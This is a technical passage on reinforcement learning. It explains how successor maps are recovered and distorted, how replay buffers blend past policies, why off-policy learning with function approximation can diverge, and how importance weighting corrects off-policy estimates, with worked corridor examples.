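If the agent has never taken an action, that action's row keeps its initial values. In the mouse simulations those values were random, so an untried row would look like any other, and the recovery formula would turn it into a meaningless prediction.

Small errors in learned rows are sometimes harmless. Suppose the entry for G after "right" at x0 is 0.09 instead of 0.081. The recovered model then has a 0.01 chance of jumping straight from x0 to G, and the rebuilt entry for "always right" is 0.819. If M is exact, recovering the one-step model multiplies an error in a state-action row by at most (1 + γ)/γ, which is about 2.1 at γ = 0.9.

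Small errors in the map can cause large errors in the one-step model recovered from it, because the map's entries can be much larger. At γ = 0.99 a row of the map can add up to 100, while a row of the one-step model adds up to 1. Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, A and B. At each step it can choose which room to be in next, and it almost always swaps. Whichever room it picks first, it will spend about half its future in each, so the rows for "go to A" and "go to B" differ by only about 0.5 in entries of about 50. Errors of 1% are enough to exchange the two rows, even though the rows would still be 99% right as a description of the agent's habit. The recovered model would then have the two actions backwards, and the rebuilt map for an agent that starts in A and always chooses A would show 99 discounted visits to B instead of 0.

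Lehnert and Littman prove a bound for maps built on learned features, with the same (1 + γ)/γ factor plus a term for any inconsistency between the map and the model. The bound holds if the model's matrices do not stretch the feature vectors. They also show that, under this condition, the error in a predicted reward grows at most linearly with the length of the action sequence. With stretching, it may grow exponentially.

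Features can also discard information even when the map has no errors. In one of their examples, state A always leads to C, while state B leads to D or E with equal probability. If the features of C are the average of those of D and E, then A and B have identical successor features. The map still gives the correct expected rewards, but it doesn't show that B's outcome is random while A's is certain.

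When features merge states that behave differently, the recovered model again depends on the habit. Suppose the agent in the corridor cannot tell x0 from x1 and has a single state, "corridor". In the habit's data, ten of every eleven moves right start from x0 and stay in the corridor, and the eleventh leads to G. Rebuilding "always right" from those proportions gives G an entry of 0.45. If the data came from an agent that always went right, half the moves would lead to G, and the same calculation for the same policy in the same corridor would give 0.82. Merging is harmless only if the merged states respond alike to every action, and Lehnert and Littman show that the proportions then no longer depend on how often the agent visited each state.

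Useful compression is possible. One study compressed a 100-square grid into 80 features, using data from random actions that covered every square and action, and the resulting map predicted rewards along random 200-step action sequences with relatively small errors. Chen and colleagues got much worse results with successor features in a harder test, where 64 background quantities that no action could affect dominated the observations and the model had to pass everything through eight numbers. Recovering a one-step model depends on the differences between actions, but on all four tasks the model's squared error on those differences was slightly larger than if it had predicted no differences at all.

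An observer who gets 0.081 from an exact table and reports it as the result of always going right has misread a correct map, and a matrix inversion will fix the mistake. If the agent never tried the action, or the differences between rows are smaller than the learning error, or the features have merged states that matter, the map itself is wrong and no way of reading it will help. Checking that the recovered rows are valid probability distributions catches some of these faults. It would catch the jump from x0 to G, because that row adds up to 1.01, but it would miss the exchanged rooms and the merged corridor.

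An observer can rebuild the accurate forecast, 0.81, from the agent's own table, but unless the agent does the same calculation, it uses 0.081 when it evaluates going right.

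## Maps trained on stored experience describe a blend of past policies

So far we have assumed one fixed behaviour policy. Most agents change their policy as they learn, and many keep training on transitions collected under policies they have since dropped. They store these transitions in a *replay buffer*. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design, in which the buffer has a fixed size, each new transition replaces the oldest, and the learner samples from the buffer at random. A common setting for agents that play Atari video games stores a million transitions and updates the network once every four transitions. The oldest transitions in such a buffer come from a policy 250,000 updates out of date.

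Suppose the corridor agent changes its ways. It spends 100 episodes going right one time in ten, then 100 episodes going right nine times in ten, and its buffer keeps everything. On average the buffer contains these counts:

| Policy | Visits to x0 | Right from x0 | Visits to x1 | Right from x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, right 10% of the time | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Later, right 90% of the time | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 |
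| Whole buffer | 200 | 100 | 100 | 82 |

### Which next action enters the update

A learner with a state-action map replays a stored move from s to s′ by action a. It doesn't matter that an old policy chose a, because the row M(s, a, ·) describes what follows a. The policy affects the update through the next action, which is commonly chosen in one of three ways.

The learner can use a′, the action the agent actually took next:

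M(s, a, ·) ← M(s, a, ·) + α [ 1ₛ + γM(s′, a′, ·) − M(s, a, ·) ]

It can ignore a′ and draw an action b from the current policy, π(· | s′):

M(s, a, ·) ← M(s, a, ·) + α [ 1ₛ + γM(s′, b, ·) − M(s, a, ·) ]

Or it can use â, the action with the highest value Q(s′, â):

M(s, a, ·) ← M(s, a, ·) + α [ 1ₛ + γM(s′, â, ·) − M(s, a, ·) ]

With a reward at G only, 82 of every 100 stored next actions at x1 are "right", so the entry for G after "right" at x0 settles at 0.9 × 0.82 × 0.9 = 0.6642. This value reflects the buffer's blended policy. The current policy goes right nine times in ten, which gives 0.729, and the greedy update gives 0.81. If the only reward were at home, the greedy entry would be 0, even with the same buffer and corridor.

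*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) uses the current policy's action. Its agent imitates an expert by comparing its own successor features with the expert's, so features that described its past behaviour would steer it wrongly. *π2vec* (2023) applies the same substitution to a fixed historical dataset to obtain the successor features of a chosen policy without running it. *Improving Experience Replay with Successor Representation* (Yuan and Mattar, 2021) uses the greedy action in its neural-network version. Russek and colleagues' SR-Dyna algorithm also replays old moves with a greedy next action.

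Some of the buffer's influence remains after the next action is substituted. In *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning*, McLeod, Lo and colleagues train successor features for several fixed policies at once, averaging over each policy's own next actions. They point out that the agent's behaviour still determines how often the learner sees each state. This hardly matters when the map is stored as a table, but a network that can't fit every state exactly will fit the frequent ones best, so its errors shift to different states as the behaviour changes.

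Multi-step targets can also include old actions, because the learner follows the recording for several moves before it uses its own prediction. In the corridor, a two-move target includes the recorded choice at x1, so the entry for G is again 0.6642, even if the learner picks the greedy action afterwards.

With a state-only map, the learner can't substitute the current policy's choice of action, because the update contains no next action and the old action has already determined s′. Each time the learner replays a move from x1 to home, x1's row shifts towards home, even if the current policy would never turn back. To make the map describe the current policy, the learner has to weight each transition by how much more or less likely that policy is to make the move than the policy that originally made it. *Efficient Off-Policy Learning for High-Dimensional Action Spaces* (2024) uses such weights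 and stores each action's original probability in the buffer, because keeping or evaluating the full mixture of past policies would take a lot of memory or computation.

### How the blend forms

Let Nⱼ(s) be the number of stored visits that policy j made to state s. The policy took action a on a fraction πⱼ(a | s) of them. Across the whole buffer, the fraction of visits to s on which the agent took a is therefore

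β(a | s) = Σⱼ Nⱼ(s) πⱼ(a | s) / Σⱼ Nⱼ(s)

At each state, the blended policy β weights each past policy in proportion to how often it visited that state, a weighting that *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) also derives for replay buffers. A state-only learner that samples the buffer evenly draws next states in the proportions that β would produce, so its map converges to (I − γP_β)⁻¹, where P_β is β's transition matrix.

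In the corridor, β goes right with probability 100/200 = 0.5 at x0 and 82/100 = 0.82 at x1. The entry for G is 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738 from x1 and 0.81 × 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.3321 from x0. Two tempting shortcuts go wrong:

| | Entry for G from x0 | Entry for G from x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Early policy | 0.0081 | 0.09 |
| Later policy | 0.6561 | 0.81 |
| Buffer's blend | 0.3321 | 0.738 |
| Equal average of the two maps | 0.3321 | 0.45 |
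| Map of the equally averaged policy | 0.2025 | 0.45 |

Averaging the two maps equally works at x0, where both policies start equally often, but fails at x1, where nine of every ten visits come from the later policy. Averaging the policies state by state fails at x0 as well, because it treats the choices in the two rooms as unrelated. They are related in the data because an agent that has reached x1 is probably following the policy that favours going right.

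The agent never followed the blended policy. Each of its real policies behaved the same way in both rooms, but the blend is less likely to move forward at the entrance than further in. This difference comes from which episodes reached x1, so an observer would be wrong to read it as a trait of the agent.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove a general result behind this construction. For any policy followed within an episode, even one that depends on memory, some memoryless policy has the same expected discounted visits to every state-action pair. This holds whenever γ is below 1. To apply the result to a replay buffer, they imagine an agent that picks one of the past policies at random at the start of each episode.

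The match is between visit counts, so the paths can still differ. In their example, an agent repeats one action a fixed number of times and then leaves, while its memoryless counterpart leaves with the same probability at every step, so its stays vary in length. The match also requires discounted counts, but an ordinary buffer counts every move equally. Suppose an agent always spends exactly ten steps in a room before leaving. Its discounted visits at γ = 0.9 come to 6.51, but a learner that samples the ten steps evenly estimates a one-in-ten chance of leaving at each step, so its entry for the room settles at 5.26. A map trained on a buffer can therefore be wrong even for an agent that has only ever followed one policy, if that policy relies on memory.

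### Paths that no agent took

Suppose the corridor also has a side door into x1. One agent enters at x0, goes right, and always turns back at x1. Another enters by the side door and always goes right. Each records 100 episodes. Half the stored moves out of x1 lead to G, so a state-only map has an entry of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405 for G in x0's row, even though neither agent ever travels from x0 to G.

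Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) use a five-state example in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* to prove that such cases exist. More data from the same policies would not remove the mismatch. They regard the joining of separate recordings, known as stitching, as an advantage because it lets an agent find routes that nobody demonstrated. Stitching does help an agent choose where to go, but 0.405 is wrong as a prediction of what either agent would have done.

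Bootstrapping is what joins the recordings. A learner that averages complete recorded futures would give G an entry of 0 from x0. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, work out the difference for data from several policies. Temporal-difference learning approximates the map of the blended policy, while learning from whole trajectories approximates an average of the separate maps:

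M̂(s, :) = Σⱼ p(j | s) Mⱼ(s, :)

where p(j | s) is the share of visits to s that policy j made. In the corridor with one entrance the two results agree, at 0.3321 and 0.738. They come apart where paths from different places meet.

A state-action map trained with stored next actions is an intermediate case. With the side door, it gives 0 for G after "right" at x0, because "left" follows every recorded move from x0 to x1. The map joins two recordings only where they share both a room and the action taken there. "The buffer's blended policy" therefore describes this map exactly only if the agent's next action does not depend on how it reached the room.

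These distinctions are less sharp in neural networks, so the algebra predicts exactly what a table will contain but only roughly what a network will. Lawson and colleagues used several predictive objectives to help an imitating agent on simulated robot tasks, where the training recordings were mostly short fragments. Their method, which learns from whole trajectories, had an average success rate of 35%, against 32% with a temporal-difference map and 26% with imitation alone. Its internal distances also tracked shortest paths through the mazes more closely (a correlation of 0.66 against 0.53). Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, offer an explanation: recorded paths hardly ever cross in large worlds, so any learner has to join them by treating similar states alike. In their box-moving tasks, learners trained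 on whole returns also recombined experience. Temporal-difference learners did slightly better, but the size of the network mattered more.

### How sampling changes the blend

Learners often sample some stored moves more than others, and the counts in the formula for β then become sums of sampling weights. If the corridor learner samples the later policy's episodes three times as often, the blend goes right with probability 0.7 at x0 and 0.871 at x1. The entry for G from x0 rises from 0.3321 to 0.4941, still well below the later policy's own 0.6561. Weighting whole episodes always gives a blend that some memoryless policy could produce, as *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023) notes.

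Favouring recent data can increase statistical error. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) finds that sampling evenly gives the lowest statistical error in the long run, but sampling that favours the regions the current policy visits can get close to its own limit in fewer updates. *Policy as Data* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which a short buffer makes estimates noisier and a long one can bias them towards older policies.

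Prioritised replay, which favours moves with large prediction errors, can give the map transition odds that no policy could produce. Suppose an action leads to G or home with equal probability, and the learner replays the trips to G three times as often because they were surprising. Unless the learner corrects for this, its map will treat G as three times as likely as home. Substituting a different next action won't help, because the distortion is in the sampled next state, s′.

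In *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive*, Zhang, Wetzel and colleagues (2019) trained successor features on a buffer of stored experience. Eight copies of the agent filled the buffer, each switching at random between a policy that pursued the task and one that explored. A quarter of every training batch came from moves with unusually large errors. They state that the resulting features describe a mixture of current and past behaviour policies from all eight copies. This suited them because they wanted an exploration bonus that reflected everything the agents had tried.

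In a tabular version of their method, Yuan and Mattar multiply a move's priority by the map's own entry for the state where the move began, so that the agent rehearses places it expects to revisit. Because this factor is the same for every action in a state, it changes how quickly the agent learns each row of the map but does not change the blend of policies in that row.

Priorities can go out of date too. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a priority recorded at collection becomes a less reliable guide to a move's usefulness as the policy changes, and makes priorities decay exponentially with age.

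A small buffer that never gets new data can give wrong entries even for the policy that filled it. With ten episodes under the original corridor habit, there is about a 90% chance that none reaches G (0.99¹⁰ = 0.904). In that case, the map's entry for G from x0 is exactly 0, however long the learner trains. If one of the ten episodes reaches G, the entry is 0.081, ten times too high.

Agents that pursue different goals often *relabel* their data. The learner takes an old episode and treats a place the agent reached later in it as though that had been the goal all along. The data then seem to come from a policy pursuing the new goal, and relabelling favours episodes in which the agent was lucky. In the slippery corridor, where "right" succeeds one time in ten, an agent that always tries to go right reaches G in one episode out of 100. If the learner labels only those episodes as attempts to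 reach G, every "right" in them succeeded, and the map for "heading for G" has an entry of 0.81 instead of 0.0081.

Relabelling within an episode also never pairs a start with a goal from a different recording. Ghugare and colleagues addressed this by taking new goals from other episodes that passed near the original goal. In the side-door corridor, that would pair x0 with G. The change improved generalisation by up to a factor of 2.5 in their tests.

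### A map that trails its policy

When the policy keeps changing, a map can be out of date even if every update uses the current policy's action. Carvalho and colleagues say that successor features learned alongside a policy have to be updated with it, which takes time. If the policy drifts steadily, a row with learning rate α lags its target by about 1/α updates. That target includes the next row, which also lags, so the delays add up along a path. With α = 0.01, the effect of a choice five moves ahead arrives about 500 updates late, counting updates to each row. Many learners, including Jain and colleagues', also compute their targets from a slowly updated copy of the network, which adds to the delay.

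*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) showed that an agent has to relearn its successor features for each new optimal policy. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) avoids this relearning by computing the features for one fixed policy, while the agent acts greedily on the resulting values. These features don't go out of date when the agent's behaviour changes, but only because they describe the fixed policy rather than that behaviour.

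How far real maps lag behind the current policy or blend past ones is mostly unknown. Fedus and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of old data at scale, by varying the age of the oldest policy in the buffer across 14 Atari games. With a million stored moves, making the oldest policy ten times older cut the median score by 56.8%, and making it ten times younger raised it by 16.9%. But they held the number of updates fixed, so agents with younger buffers also collected more fresh experience. With the largest buffer, the pattern reversed, and younger data hurt performance in two games with very rare rewards. They also note that age is only a loose proxy for how much a policy has changed, since an agent might cycle through a few old policies.

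Other researchers measure the change in policy directly. *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) compares each replayed action with what the current network would do in the same state. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) checks stored data for policy drift in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Older data failed the check more often, but some of the newest data failed too, so age alone predicted drift poorly.

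All of these studies measure scores or actions, not predictive maps. By the identity for M′ − M, the same difference in actions can change a map a lot or hardly at all. Few studies directly measure the blend or the lag in a learned successor map, and none of those described here does. The experiment would be easy in a small world. One could save the policy at intervals during training, compute the exact maps for each saved policy and for the blend, and see which of them the learned map most resembles.

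## Why learning about one policy from another's data can diverge

A learner that keeps its map in a table can learn the correct map for another policy by replaying old moves and bootstrapping from that policy's actions, provided its data cover the moves that policy makes. Most environments are too large for a table, so the learner has to compute the entries from features that many states share. The same updates can then make the entries grow without bound, even when every correct entry is zero.

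Learning can diverge when it combines off-policy learning, bootstrapping and *function approximation*, which means computing predictions from shared parameters instead of storing a separate number for each state. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook calls this combination the *deadly triad*. A learner can usually combine any two of the three safely. If it stores each state's prediction separately in a table, an update at one state doesn't change the predictions for other states. Without bootstrapping, the training targets come from completed recordings, so they stay fixed during training. With on-policy data, the agent keeps visiting the states whose predictions serve as targets, so it keeps correcting those predictions.

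The convergence guarantee for on-policy data covers only predictions that are linear in the features. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, cites a case in which on-policy training also diverged. Murphy attributes divergence to bootstrapping methods typically having no fixed objective to minimise. Each update changes the target as well as the prediction.

### Two rooms that share a weight

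*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the problem with a two-state example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, which can be set in the corridor. Under "always right" the agent never goes home, so the correct entries for x0 and x1 in the map's column for home are both 0. If the learner has a single weight w, and the feature is 1 for x0 and 2 for x1, then its estimates of these entries are w and 2w. Both are exactly right when w = 0.

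Let the data come from an agent that sometimes goes right at x0 but never at x1. The only recorded move that "always right" would also make is the one from x0 to x1. With a step size of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each replay of that move changes the weight to

w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w

The weight grows by 8% per update and doubles about every nine updates. If it starts at 1, the entry for x1 passes 10 after 21 updates, although no entry in any map can exceed 10 at this discount. After 90 updates the weight is above 1,000. It grows because raising x0's entry raises x1's entry, which is the target, by twice as much. The weight will grow like this at any discount factor above 0.5.

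Updating x1 as well prevents the divergence. The move from x1 to G has a target of 0, because the episode ends there without a visit home, so the update gives w + 0.1 × (0 − 2w) × 2 = 0.6w. The last factor of 2 is x1's feature, which scales its updates. One update of each kind multiplies the weight by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648, so repeating the pair shrinks the weight to zero. An agent that always went right would produce both updates in equal numbers, because it leaves x1 every time it enters.

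The weight still diverges under the original habit, which goes right one time in ten in both rooms, because that habit produces too few updates at x1. In 100 episodes, it makes on average ten usable moves out of x0 and one out of x1, which together multiply the weight by 1.08¹⁰ × 0.6 ≈ 1.30.

How many updates x1 needs depends on what follows it. If going right at x1 led back to x1, each update there would shrink the weight by only 4%, and equal numbers of updates in the two rooms would not be enough. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that in their version, equal updating still diverges at high discount factors. An agent that always went right would stay in x1 and update it repeatedly.

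In a table, by contrast, x0's entry would rise towards 0.9 times x1's entry and stop. If the entries started at 1 and 2, x0's would settle at 1.8. That value is still wrong, because the data contain nothing to correct x1's entry, but it doesn't keep growing.

### Why values and maps diverge together

The general condition takes three matrices. Φ has one row of features for each state. D is diagonal and holds the share of updates that each state receives. P′ is the alternative policy's transition matrix, as before. If r is the list of rewards, the average update to the weights is

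w ← w + α(b − Aw), with A = ΦᵀD(I − γP′)Φ and b = ΦᵀDr

The reward appears only in b. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015) point out in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* that b does not affect stability, because only A multiplies the weights at every step. Ghosh and Bellemare (2020) give the exact criterion for stability in *Representations for Stable Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*: with a small enough step size, learning converges from every starting point if and only if all eigenvalues of A have positive real parts.

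Each column of a successor map is a value function for a reward of 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else. Learning the whole map therefore means running this update once per column, with the same A but a different b each time. If value learning is unstable for some features and data, every column of a map built on them is unstable too, unless the column's starting weights happen to have no error in the unstable direction. The same applies to successor features, with each feature used as the reward.

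With one feature, A is a single number. In the corridor, it is −0.8 times x0's share of the updates plus 4 times x1's share. When the data come from "always right" itself, each room gets half the updates, so A is 1.6. With the original habit's data, x0 gets 10/11 of the updates and x1 gets 1/11, so A is −0.36.

Sutton and colleagues' proof that on-policy learning is stable doesn't apply here, because it requires every column of D(I − γP′) to sum to at least zero. For a given state, that sum is its share of the updates minus γ times the rate at which the alternative policy would enter it from the states being updated. When the data come from the policy being learned about, the sum is never negative, because the agent can't enter a state more often than it visits it. With the habit's data, the sum for x1 is 1/11 − 0.9 × 10/11 = −0.73.

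Learning can diverge even when the weights can represent the correct values exactly, so using a single weight to describe two rooms, though very crude, is not a general explanation. Baird's counterexample of 1995 has seven states, no rewards and eight weights, which are enough to represent any set of values. One action always leads to the seventh state, and the other leads to one of the first six at random. The alternative policy always takes the first action, while the behaviour policy, as *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (2023) describes it, takes it only one time in seven. The correct values are all zero, yet the learned weights diverge. Ghosh and Bellemare observe that Baird's features can express the same value functions as a table, for which learning would be stable. The two representations differ in how an update at one state affects the values of the others.

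### How often deep networks diverge

Deep Q-networks, which learned to play many Atari games in the 2010s, combine all three parts of the triad and mostly work. To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants on each of 57 games, three times each, for about 20 million frames per run. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 no true value could exceed 100. They used the term *soft divergence* for runs whose estimates exceeded that limit.

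No run produced infinite values. Soft divergence, though, occurred in 61% of the runs that used plain Q-learning, where the greedy action supplies the target. Estimates often climbed above a million and then fell back below 100. For plain Q-learning, the rate depended on each part of the triad:

| Change to the learner | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| From one-step to ten-step targets | 94% to 21% |
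| From small to larger networks | 53% to 67% |
| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | 52% to 77% |

The result for network size went against the prediction that bigger networks would behave more like tables. Ten-step targets improved stability the most, because they rely less on the learner's own predictions. For a predictive map, though, they also let the old policy's recorded choices back into the targets.

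Agents tended to play worse in runs with soft divergence, but some played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, apparently because the actions were still ranked roughly correctly.

These were short runs with small networks by today's standards, and the agents could go on collecting data. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset has no such chance to correct its errors. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) derives a measure that predicts divergence in this case. The measure compares how far a training step moves the network's prediction at a recorded action with how far it moves the prediction at the action used for the target. For the two rooms the calculation is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, the same growth term as before. When the two policies are close, the two movements are nearly equal, so the discount makes the result negative and training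 is stable. When the values diverge, the policy's actions tend to drift to the extremes of the permitted range, where a network can extrapolate without limit.

The same work found two ways to prevent this. One is to keep the learned policy close to the recorded one, which biases the policy. The other is layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network without adding this bias. Neither is guaranteed to work in every case. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, cites experiments from 2021 in which neural networks showed the same instability even with some pretraining of their features.

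### Remedies and what they cost

The most common remedy is a *target network*, a copy of the learner that supplies the bootstrapped targets and changes only occasionally. In the Atari experiments, the two methods that took their target values from such a copy were the most stable. The copy slows the feedback but doesn't always stop it. Suppose the learner in the two rooms is trained only on the move out of x0 and refreshes its copy every 100 updates. Between refreshes, w settles at 1.8 times the copy's weight, so it grows by a factor of 1.8 per hundred updates instead of about 2,200. Kang notes that a target network makes learning steadier but, if learning converges, doesn't change the solution it converges to.

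Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, proved that linear learning converges if the learner combines a slowly changing target network with a penalty on large weights, under some conditions on the size of the features. On Baird's counterexample, the standard methods diverged even with a mild penalty, while the versions with a target network converged without one. In the two rooms, however, with updates only at x0, the versions with a target network would converge only if the penalty's coefficient exceeded 0.8. A penalty also pulls the learned entries towards zero, including those that should be large.

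*Gradient* methods change the update so that it descends a fixed objective. *High-probability sample complexities for policy evaluation with linear function approximation* (2023) reports that one such method reached an error below 0.01 on Baird's counterexample after 100,000 steps, averaged over 100 trials, while ordinary off-policy learning diverged. Gradient methods need a second set of weights, with its own step size that must be tuned for each problem. A map needs a second set for every column. The methods also differ in how close they get to the correct weights. *R-GTD* (2026) reports that an older gradient method finished Baird's problem at an average distance of 1.58 from them, against 0.73 for the best version of a new regularised method.

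Sutton and colleagues' *emphatic* method keeps one set of learned weights and changes how much each update counts. It weights each state by the discounted number of times the alternative policy would reach it, starting from the states the habit visits. In 100 episodes the habit visits x0 100 times and x1 ten times. Following "always right" from each of those visits gives x0 a weight of 100 and x1 a weight of 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100, so the two rooms count equally and A is 1.6 again. This works in general. If d lists the habit's visits and f lists the emphatic weights, then fᵀ(I − γP′) = dᵀ, so the column sums in the stability proof cannot be negative.

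The drawback is noisy updates, because the learner has to build up the emphasis along each recorded path by multiplying importance weights, the ratios of the two policies' probabilities. Under the original habit, every right turn multiplies the running emphasis by 0.9 × 10 = 9 before adding 1. The emphasis is 10 at x1, and in a corridor that needs five turns, it would be 7,381 in the last room before G, which the habit reaches once in 10,000 episodes. The learner would go a long time without an update from that room and then make a very large one. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2025) extended the theory of stable learning to off-policy methods with traces that can grow without bound, but a guarantee about the limit is little help with a realistic amount of data.

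Another approach is to keep the same update and choose better features. Ghosh and Bellemare tested several kinds of features in a four-room environment, where the learner had to evaluate a near-optimal policy using data collected by moving at random.

| Features | Stable? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading singular vectors of the successor representation | Not for most small numbers of features | Low error, if learning converges |
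| Schur basis | Yes | About ten times as much data to estimate |
| "Safe" Laplacian | Yes | Permanent loss of accuracy |
| Orthogonal Krylov basis | Usually | Requires the reward in advance |

The top row is a problem for anyone who wants to compress a predictive map. Singular vectors give the closest approximation to the map's table for a given number of features, but a close approximation can still change the eigenvalues on which stability depends. A Schur basis preserves those eigenvalues because one step under the alternative policy turns any combination of its features into another combination of the same features. The orthogonal Krylov basis, built from one reward and its expected values at later steps, did well in the tests but suits a predictive map poorly, since the map is meant to work for rewards that nobody has specified yet. All of these features are computed from the transition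 matrix of the policy under evaluation, so a new alternative policy may need new features.

### Stable but wrong

A learner can also converge to entries that are badly wrong, which is harder to notice than divergence. Kolter therefore argued in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (2011) that convergence is not a sufficient test of an off-policy method.

When learning converges, the weights satisfy Aw = b. With on-policy data, the error of this solution is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow, with both errors averaged over the states the policy visits. With off-policy data there is no such limit, because solving for w means dividing by A, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

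Kolter's example has two states, and from each, the next state is equally likely to be either one. At γ = 0.99 their true values are 1 and 1.05, and their features are 1 and 1.051, so a weight of 1 fits the values almost exactly. If each state supplies half of the updates, as it would under the policy itself, the learned weight is 0.998. Despite the good features, Kolter's formula gives a weight of 1.31 when the first state supplies 70% of the updates and 3.68 when it supplies 71%. Learning is stable in both cases, but the solution becomes infinite just above 71%.

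The corridor's column for G shows the same effect in a map. The correct entries under "always right" are 0.81 for x0 and 0.9 for x1. One weight with features 1 and 2 can't match both, and the best compromise is between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on how much each room counts. The solution the learner is aiming for depends on the habit that supplied the data:

| Habit's chance of going right | Ordinary learning with small steps | Solution for x0's entry |
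|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Diverges | −0.45 |
| 0.19 | Diverges | −8.55 |
| 0.21 | Converges | 9.45 |
| 0.3 | Converges | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | Converges | 0.75 |
| 1 | Converges | 0.56 |

*Online Off-policy Prediction* (2018) notes that gradient methods have the same fixed point as ordinary temporal-difference learning. Given data from the original habit, a gradient method would therefore converge steadily to −0.45 expected visits to G.

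Kolter proposes reweighting the data so that their distribution falls within a set for which an error bound holds. The bound loosens as the data differ more from what the alternative policy would visit, and the learner has to solve an optimisation problem to find the weights. Penalising large weights can also help. On Kolter's example, Zhang and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.01 left the spike in the error, while penalties of 0.02 and 0.03 removed it. Someone who didn't already know the right answer would have had trouble choosing a penalty.

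An observer can catch the worst cases by checking that every entry lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the corridor. Because x1's entry is twice x0's, this check rejects the first three rows of the table and passes the rest. An observer who also knew that the episode ends at G, so that no entry in G's column can exceed 1, could reject the remaining rows because their x1 entries are above 1. But an observer who read only x0's entry of 0.75 would have no reason to doubt it, and could not tell from it that a slightly different habit would have produced 1.35.

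## Correcting by importance weights

In the corridor, a learner with one shared weight made different predictions for the same alternative policy depending on which behaviour policy had supplied its data. *Importance sampling* corrects for this more directly by reweighting the data. The learner counts a recorded path more heavily if the alternative policy would follow it more often than the behaviour policy did, and less heavily if less often. The resulting estimates are right on average, but they can require an enormous amount of data, and some common ways of reducing the amount required also change which policy the estimates describe.

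### Weighting a whole path

Write π for the alternative policy and μ for the habit. The probability of a path is a product of the policy's probability for each action and the world's probability for each next state. The world is the same under both policies, so its probabilities cancel when one path probability is divided by the other. What remains is the path's importance weight:

w = π(a₀ | s₀)/μ(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁)/μ(a₁ | s₁) × …

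Let X be anything an observer can measure on a path, such as its discounted visits to G. Then

E_π[X] = Σ p_π(path) X = Σ p_μ(path) w X = E_μ[wX]

An observer can therefore estimate what would happen under the alternative policy by averaging wX over the habit's episodes. The observer needs to know the two policies' probabilities, but not how the world works. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) develops several versions of this idea for reinforcement learning.

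If the alternative policy is "always right", any path with a left turn has weight 0. The path to G has probability 0.01 under the habit and weight 10 × 10 = 100, so on average one episode in a hundred contributes 100 × 0.81 = 81 and the rest contribute nothing. The average is 0.81, the correct value, but the standard deviation is about 8.06 per episode. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the correct value takes 9,900 episodes.

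With 100 episodes, the estimate is exactly zero 37% of the time because no episode reaches G. The observed spread is then also zero, so the usual error bar doesn't show that the estimate is unreliable.

The problem grows quickly with the length of the path. In a corridor with five turns, the same 10% precision takes about ten million episodes. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that if the ratios at each step are independent and have the same distribution, the mean square of the path's weight is the mean square of a single step's ratio, raised to the power of the number of steps. In a worked example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance is 2.8 after 4 steps, 256 after 16 and 5.8 billion after 64. In the survey's estimates from 100,000 simulated episodes, the variance was lower for 64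 steps than for 32, because the paths that account for most of the variance were too rare to appear.

### Weighting one decision at a time

Part of this noise is avoidable. The agent visits x1 before its second turn, so that turn should not affect the visit's weight. Precup and colleagues' *per-decision* estimator weights each event only by the ratios of the actions that led up to it. The estimate is still right on average because the later ratios average 1. Multiplying the habit's probability for each action by π/μ gives the alternative's probability for that action, and these probabilities sum to 1.

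This lowers the standard deviation of the entry for x1 from 8.95 to 2.7, and the number of episodes needed for 10% precision from 9,900 to 900. It doesn't help with G, since both turns come before G.

A temporal-difference learner can use a single ratio at a time. After a move from s to s′ by action a, it sets ρ = π(a | s)/μ(a | s) and updates the row for s:

M(s, :) ← M(s, :) + αρ [ 1ₛ + γM(s′, :) − M(s, :) ]

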